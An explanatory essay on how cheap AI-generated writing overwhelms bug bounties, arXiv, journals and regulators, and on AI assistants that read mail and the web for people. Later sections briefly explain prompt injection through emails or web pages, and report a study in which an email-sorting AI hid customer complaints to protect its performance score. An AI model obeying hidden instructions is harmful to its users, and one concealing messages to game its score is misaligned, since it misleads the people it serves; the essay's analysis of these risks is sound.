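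Wildhouse Publishing's *ai and book publishing* (2026) describes a series of magazines closing to submissions, some with no reopening date, and editors turning to writers they already trust. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* cites a report on a publication that takes pitches only by phone.

### Bug reports that turn out to be true

In open-source software, AI-generated vulnerability reports first got worse and then got much better. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer tool with billions of installations, which for years paid people who found security flaws. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how LLMs affected that program, and includes a report of a crash that never happened in a function that didn't exist. Curl stopped paying on February 1, 2026.

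The fake reports have practically disappeared since the spring, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026). Ending the payments may have helped, but the models also improved at about the same time. The project has since received hundreds of reports, all written with some help from AI, and most are accurate. Many include a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be the hard part of a report to produce.

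Accurate reports take longer to deal with. Stenberg estimates that each one takes hours to days, and curl was getting about ten a day in late October 2026. Even at two hours each, that is 20 hours of work a day for a small team. A better filter wouldn't solve this, because most of the reports are worth reading. Curl also can't ignore the minor ones, because another organization in the public system for numbering security flaws would then register them.

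Since October 26, the curl project has required people to report low and medium severity flaws in public, where anyone can help. More than 90% of recent reports were below high severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) expects the change to spread the work without reducing it, and admits that it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. The project has also limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes, whether or not they use AI.

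Error reports have kept arriving in large numbers. On November 5, a free scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had joined voluntarily, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, 44 of them low severity. Stenberg says other people would have found and reported the same flaws without the scan. Newsroom America reported on November 29 that Donald Knuth, a computer scientist famous for paying readers who find mistakes in his books, had temporarily stopped accepting error reports because LLMs let readers produce them faster than he could check them.

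### Research papers

arXiv is a free archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteers check that submissions are suitable. It received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The latest month also generated almost 9,000 support requests, more than one for every five papers.

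In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review (*Attention Authors*, 2025). The reason, quoted in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, was that LLMs make papers without new results especially quick to write. Since January 2026, a university email address has no longer been enough for first-time submitters to arXiv, who need an established author to vouch for them unless they have already co-authored a paper there.

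Neither rule stopped the growth. Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three under review at once. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count toward the limit, and that the pace of science now depends on how much time volunteers have rather than how much science people do. Someone whose AI agents run analyses overnight may have more than two real results a month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools.

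The limit of two papers a month applies only to the person who submits them, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. A group of ten could still post 20 papers a month, ten times as many as someone working alone. The limit is two months old, so it is too early to tell whether it works.

Journals have the same problem. The editors of *Organization Science*, in *More Versus Better* (2026), report that they reject most of the low-quality AI-assisted papers, many at the first screening, but that the screening is a heavy burden. They also blame pressure to publish. *AI is flooding peer review*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that submissions rose most at business schools that had responded strongly to a ranking based on numbers of papers. *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* (Reiter, 2026) describes a computational linguistics journal receiving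 a 40-page manuscript on an unrelated subject, apparently because an AI agent had sent it to many journals.

If AI makes papers easier to write, a long list of them is weaker evidence about its author. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* summarizes a model by Wang that predicts this for young researchers applying for pre-doctoral positions.

Conferences have tried to make authors contribute reviews or money in return for the attention their papers use. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received about 21,600 papers in 2025, up from about 9,500 in 2020. In 2025, the computer vision conference CVPR required qualified authors to review other people's papers, and rejected 19 papers whose authors had reviewed irresponsibly. If each paper needs three reviews and has one author who writes three, the supply of reviews keeps up with any number of papers. This requirement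 doesn't guarantee good reviews, since an author in a hurry can have an LLM write them. The AI conference IJCAI introduced a $100 fee for 2026 but waived it for papers whose authors had submitted nothing else, so most newcomers pay nothing.

### Comments to regulators

American agencies generally must invite comments on proposed rules and respond to the significant ones. In 2017, the FCC received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favoring some websites over others. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had sent 7.7 million of them under invented names.

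Many of the fakes reused the same sentences, which made them easier to spot. In 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, showed that a language model could produce fakes without this repetition. He used one to write 1,001 distinct comments on a proposed change in Idaho to Medicaid, the public health insurance program. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and people in a follow-up test couldn't tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them.

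An agency has an advantage over an employer because it doesn't have to choose among the people who write to it. Staff can group the comments and answer each argument once, however many ways it is worded. This works only if officials don't treat the number of comments as a measure of public opinion. In 2025, the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase down gas heaters, many of them organized through an AI-assisted campaign platform, and its board rejected the plan. Board members may have had other reasons, but a count of that size is hard for an elected official to ignore.

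### What the defenses cost

The table applies the three tests to the main defenses.

| Defense | Reader's work as volume grows | How senders can adapt | Wanted messages it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per person (arXiv, curl) | Falls per sender, but grows with the number of senders | Take turns with co-authors, or open more accounts | Extra work by productive honest people |
| Separate queue (*Clarkesworld*) | Grows for one editor, not for the other readers | Generate only part of the story | Few, though some arrive late |
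| Ending rewards (curl) | No extra work | Report anyway, for credit or practice | Reports from people who worked for the money |
| Reviewing in return (CVPR) | Grows in step with the supply of reviewers | Write careless or AI-generated reviews | Papers by authors who fail to review properly |
| Endorsement (arXiv) | Falls on established authors | Find a careless endorser | Papers by people without contacts |
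| Interviews and trials | Grows with each candidate, unless AI does the interviewing | Get help from AI during a remote interview | Candidates the employer has no time to see |
| Past reviews (Freelancer.com) | Almost none | Buy fake reviews | Good work by newcomers |

Busy employers will be drawn to relying on past reviews because it takes the least work and is fairly hard to get around. But in Galdin and Silbert's data, about 84% of the people who applied for jobs after ChatGPT's release had never been hired on the site, and an employer who looks only at applicants with a record there would ignore all of them.

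## AI systems that read on people's behalf

An employer without time to read every application could have an LLM read them all. At the prices given earlier, a short email costs 1.6 cents to write with GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.4 cents to read. The volume of cheap writing might not matter if people could hand all their reading to AI, but an employer also needs to know whether an application is true, and checking that takes much longer than reading it.

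### Ignore, check or trust

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models readers who face more research papers than they can check. Each author has a reputation ρ, the probability that a paper by that author is correct. Using a correct paper gains the reader *V*, and using an incorrect one costs the reader *D*. Readers can ignore a paper and gain nothing, trust it without checking, or check it at a cost *c* and use it only if it is correct. Their expected gains are

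trusting: ρ*V* − (1 − ρ)*D*

checking: ρ*V* − *c*

Checking therefore beats ignoring when ρ is above *c*/*V*, and beats trusting when ρ is below 1 − *c*/*D*.

If *V* = 1 and *D* = 2, a wrong result does twice as much harm as a correct one does good. When checking costs 0.4, readers ignore authors who are right less than 40% of the time, check those who are right 40% to 80% of the time, and trust the rest. When it costs 0.6, they check only authors who are right 60% to 70% of the time. When it costs two thirds, they check no one and rely on reputation alone, trusting authors who are right at least two thirds of the time and ignoring the rest.

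Cheaper writing raises *c* because it leads to more papers. Readers have a fixed amount of time, so checking one paper means passing over others, and a reader gives up more when there are more papers to choose from. The table applies Kuhle's formulas to authors whose reputations are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each author gains 1 from writing a paper and another 1 if readers use it.

| Change | Readers ignore authors below | Readers trust authors from | Share of papers checked |
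|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.35 | 0.82 | 52% |
| Writing 10 times cheaper | 0.64 | 0.68 | 6% |
| Writing 100 times cheaper | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.6% |
| Writing and checking both 10 times cheaper | 0.35 | 0.82 | 52% |
| Writing 10 times cheaper, checking 20 times cheaper | 0 | 1 | 100% |

In the second row, readers check as many papers as before, but authors write about nine times as many. Readers used to check authors who are right 60% or 70% of the time. Now they ignore the first group and trust the second without checking, so they also rely on the second group's mistakes. The band of authors who get checked widens only if the attention needed to check a paper falls proportionally faster than the cost of writing one. That hasn't happened yet for curl, whose maintainers still need hours to check each report.

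Readers already rely on reputation. Kuhle cites a 2022 experiment in which referees judged the same paper under different names. Of the referees who saw only the name of its prominent co-author, a Nobel laureate, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the name of a junior co-author.

The model holds each author's reputation fixed, which probably makes it too optimistic about trusted authors. If they use AI to write ten times as many papers, they may make more mistakes, and readers who have stopped checking won't notice.

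### When a summary repeats one mistake

Readers short of time can instead ask an AI what all the papers on a question conclude. Kuhle assumes that the AI reports the majority answer. Suppose careful papers are right 80% of the time, independently of one another, and the other papers copy their answer from the same AI. When that AI is wrong, only careful papers can outvote it. Out of 1,000 papers, 300 copies leave 700 careful ones, of which 560 are right, and the summary is correct. With 400 copies, only 480 papers are right, and the summary repeats the AI's mistake. If *s* is the share of copies, the tipping point is

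(1 − *s*) × 0.8 = 0.5, or *s* = 37.5%

Below that share, the summary of a large literature is almost always right. Above it, the summary is wrong whenever the AI is wrong, and everyone who asks gets the same wrong answer. That share falls to 17% if careful papers are right only 60% of the time.

Faster writing raises the share of papers that are copies, even if no more authors start copying. Suppose one author in ten copies the AI, and a careful paper takes as much time for independent work as for writing. Copies then make up 18% of papers. If AI makes writing ten times faster and the independent work takes as long as before, copies make up 55%.

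AI referees lower the limit further if they favor papers that agree with them. Suppose an AI referee accepts every paper that matches its own answer and half of those that don't. When that answer is wrong, the referee rejects half of the papers that could have corrected it, and the limit drops from 37.5% to 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter of dissenting papers, the summary repeats the AI's answer even when nobody has copied it. Kuhle proposes drawing summaries from unrefereed preprints, which brings the limit back to 37.5% but no higher.

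Real AI systems don't simply count papers. A system that weighed the evidence in each paper could do better than Kuhle's limit, and one that favored its own answer would do worse. The same reasoning applies to product reviews, where a seller can produce the copies on purpose.

### What people use in late 2026

Mail programs sorted messages before LLMs existed. Gmail has a Priority Inbox, and Outlook uses people's past behavior to divide mail into Focused and Other tabs. Google's newer AI Inbox reads the messages and summarizes the important ones. Mehta (2026) reports in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that it began reaching users of Google Workspace, the company's service for businesses and schools, in October, but only in English and in the United States. People with personal accounts need a paid AI subscription to use it. In November, Google (2026) extended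 AI summaries of long email threads to all adult Workspace users and turned them on by default. The same update also made emails easier to write by giving those users a tool that drafts them.

Ray, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Argo*, estimate that labeling the world's email by importance with GPT-4.1 would cost $5 to $10 billion a month. Their system reduces the cost by a factor of 148 to 167, to roughly $30 to $70 million a month. A small classifier handles yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email needs a reply. For harder labels, such as a priority from 1 to 5, the smallest language model answers first, and a larger one takes over only if the first isn't confident. The researchers scored the system by how closely it matched GPT-4.1, so the result shows that cheaper models can imitate an expensive one, but not whether either can tell which emails people care about.

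In *Measure Before You Train*, Lucca (2026) compared a simple classifier with LLMs on 231 emails from one person's inbox, 68 of which needed a reply or other action. The classifier, trained on the owner's labels, was the most accurate at sorting emails by type, at 79% against 74% for the best LLM. But it ignored 12 of the 68 emails that mattered (18%), while the LLM ignored three (4%). The LLM also created more unnecessary tasks, 19 of 24 compared with the classifier's two of seven. Running such models cost between 2 and 11 cents per thousand emails, or at most about $2 a year for someone who gets 50 a day.

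With so few emails, the LLM's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 12%. Two other people labeled 60 of the emails, and they agreed with the owner about which ones needed a reply barely more often than they would have by chance. Whether an email needs a reply apparently depends on things the owner knows that aren't in the email.

From a single email, the best LLM identified the sender's relationship to the inbox's owner, such as client or supplier, 60% of the time. When the owner had labeled another email from the same address, reusing that label was right 98.6% of the time, but this was possible for only 63% of the emails. An inbox assistant, like Kuhle's readers, therefore does best with senders who have a record.

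*Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a six-month experiment at 66 firms in which workers with an AI tool spent about two hours less on email each week.

People also use AI to read the web for them. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) cites a survey in which 10% of consumers worldwide used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier, and a field experiment in which Google's AI answers cut clicks on ordinary search results by 39.8%. After a drop that large, a publisher needs about two thirds more searches to get the same number of visits. An article that took a person days to write needs far more visits to pay for itself than an AI-written one, so the lost clicks hurt carefully written articles most.

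AI summaries depend on the facts that publishers gather. In Liu and Zhu's model, once an AI is reliable enough to draw away readers, publishers put less effort into facts that everyone can use and more into material for their most loyal readers. Some do so partly to deprive the AI of good information.

Publishers can also block AI readers. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards an Agent-First Web* that in July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of the world's internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers unless a site's owner allows them. Around that time, Anthropic crawled 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back. Bandara and colleagues argue that an AI acting for one person should have the same access as that person, with a limit on how fast it reads.

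Institutions also use AI to read what people send them. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) cites a 2023 figure from American insurance regulators that 84% of health insurers used AI to screen claims, though much of that AI was probably simpler software than today's LLMs. Hospitals have started using LLMs to write the claims.

When LLMs judge research papers, the choice of model affects the result. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two LLMs score the quality of 73,489 journal articles. The models favored different topics, with one giving relatively higher scores to machine learning research, so at least one of them must be biased.

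### A taste for AI writing

AI readers often choose AI-written text over a person's. In a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five LLMs chose between a human-written and an LLM-written description of the same product. They picked the LLM-written description 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. When GPT-4 wrote the description, all five LLMs picked it at least 77% of the time, while people picked it 36% of the time. A shop that wants to sell to both people and their shopping agents might therefore need two descriptions of each product.

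*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed the experiment to test whether each model preferred its own writing to that of other models. The difference was about two percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. A seller can therefore write one description that appeals to many AI readers, and consulting a second company's model won't remove the bias toward model-written text.

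The order of the descriptions also mattered. In one run, a model chose the first description 92% of the time, and in another, a model chose the second about 90% of the time. In the median run, order alone decided 40% of the choices. A shopping agent can show its model each pair in both orders, as the experiment did, but this doubles the cost of running the model.

Laurito and colleagues used models that are now several generations old, and the preference for AI text doesn't appear with every kind of writing. In tests of literary style, *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that models chose AI and human text about equally often when authorship was hidden. They chose the AI text only 37% to 41% of the time when it was accurately labeled, and 61% to 63% of the time when it was falsely credited to a person.

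*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reviews earlier work finding that search systems that match text by meaning also rank AI-written passages above human-written ones that say the same thing. One proposed explanation is that these systems score predictable wording as more relevant, and LLMs write predictably.

### Arguing with an AI reader

Senders can also win over an AI reader with details that a careful person would discount. *BiasScope* (2026) describes how LLMs that grade answers tend to favor the one that looks more precise, even when the precise figure is wrong. An applicant could exploit this by writing "37.4%" instead of "about a third". LLM graders also tend to favor longer explanations and familiar formatting.

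Hidden instructions are a bigger danger. An LLM receives its user's request and the text it reads as the same kind of input, so a sentence in an email or on a web page can act as a command, and a person reading the same page may never notice it. The harm depends on what the AI is allowed to do. An assistant that only summarizes can mislead its user, while one with access to email or money can send messages or make payments for the attacker. Users can limit the damage by requiring their approval for such actions.

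Mahmud and colleagues studied ordinary persuasion by having five LLMs play a game against one another. The sender had the facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and could reveal, exaggerate or omit any of them. The receiver had to work out the truth. Half of the facts were checkable, but the receiver could make only a few checks. The rules banned messages with hidden instructions. The table shows average scores on a scale from −1 to 1.

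| Model | Score as sender | Score as receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that "sender and receiver competence are largely inverse". Kimi was among the best persuaders but easy to persuade, while Gemini was the reverse. However, GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't reason step by step before it answers, did badly in both roles. Across all five models, better senders were, if anything, slightly better receivers. The conclusion therefore depends on the other four models, whose scores as senders differ by only 0.07. It is still a good reason to test how well an assistant resists persuasion instead of assuming that one that writes fluently also reads carefully.

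### Checks, second opinions and labels

Giving an AI reader ways to check claims makes senders more honest, up to a point. Mahmud and colleagues reran one pairing of sender and receiver with different rules. When the receiver couldn't check anything, the sender lied and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the sender nearly stopped lying and left out unfavorable facts instead. Similarly, an AI recruiter that can verify every job on a résumé may still not learn about a job the applicant left off.

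The receiver also improved with advice based on the best players' habits, such as which claims to check and how many checks to use. Its average score rose by 3.6%, mainly because it wasted fewer checks. Improvements of this kind widen Kuhle's checked band, but this one is far smaller than the twentyfold gain in the table.

Using several models helps if they make different mistakes. In Kuhle's example, if AI-written papers repeat the shared answer only half the time and are otherwise as reliable as careful ones, the limit doubles from 37.5% to 75%. But Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

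A reader can reduce the effect of style by first having an LLM rewrite all the competing messages in the same plain form. Żatuchin cites research in which this kind of rewriting cut models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. However, the rewriting model may drop something important.

Labels showing where a text came from would let AI readers give copies less weight. By Kuhle's formula, if 80% of papers came from one AI, each of those would have to count for less than 15% as much as a careful paper. The AI reader would first have to identify them. Bandara and colleagues propose four grades of human supervision, recorded in a signed history of each page that software can check. A signature can prove who made the claim about supervision, but not that the claim is true. Authors would also have a reason to lie, since in the tests of literary style, correctly labeling a text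 as AI-written lowered its result by about ten percentage points, and falsely labeling one as human-written raised it by about as much.

### Who the assistant works for

An assistant that no sender can fool may still fail its user. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested an AI that sorted email for a fictional product manager. The AI was told to forward anything from customers, but also that messages about billing complaints would count against its performance score. It archived all four important complaints in the inbox, so the manager would have seen no sign of them there.

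A company that sells advertising could give its assistant a similar incentive. Suppose it earns $3 each time the assistant steers someone to a particular blender, and a user who notices cancels a subscription worth $240 a year. Steering is profitable as long as it causes fewer than one cancellation for every 80 times the assistant does it. Users can't easily see which blenders the assistant passed over, whereas television viewers can see the commercials and leave.

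A company that sells advertising has an incentive to make its AI assistant favor advertisers, but it also has reasons to keep the assistant impartial. An assistant that hides useful mail or recommends bad products is less useful to its users, and subscriptions provide income that doesn't depend on advertisers. Outsiders could also test for bias by giving the assistant identical offers from companies that do and don't advertise with its maker.

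LLMs can favor some options even when no advertiser is involved. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that when people ask LLMs for advice on investments, studies, careers or startups, AI appears in most of the lists of recommendations and usually ranks first when it does. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the salary that models predicted by about 10%. Training data could explain this bias as well as a commercial motive could.

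People can avoid the conflict by running a reader on their own computer, but the smallest model Lucca ran this way ignored 25 of the 68 emails that needed action. The simple classifier also runs on an ordinary computer, and it ignored seven after it was adjusted to be more cautious. The owner first had to label about 200 emails to train it.

### Volume, adaptation and missed messages

AI readers pass the first test for sorting and summarizing, since each extra email costs a fraction of a cent and takes little or no human time. They fail it for messages that a person has to check, such as the bug reports sent to the curl project.

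Senders can tailor their messages to the AI systems that read on people's behalf. Spammers needed test accounts to learn what a mail provider's filter would block, but anyone can test a draft on the commercial model that a recipient's assistant uses and revise it until the model rates it as important. Because models make similar judgments and mistakes, a message that works on one assistant may work on many. Assistants are harder to fool when they check a message's claims against outside records, since rewording a false claim doesn't change the records.

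On the third test, the best model in Lucca's inbox missed 4% of the emails that needed action. Someone who gets 15 such emails a day would lose about two every three days. Those losses matter less if the assistant moves mail to a second folder that the person checks weekly. People who read only the summary have no such folder, and the assistant has the least information about messages from strangers.
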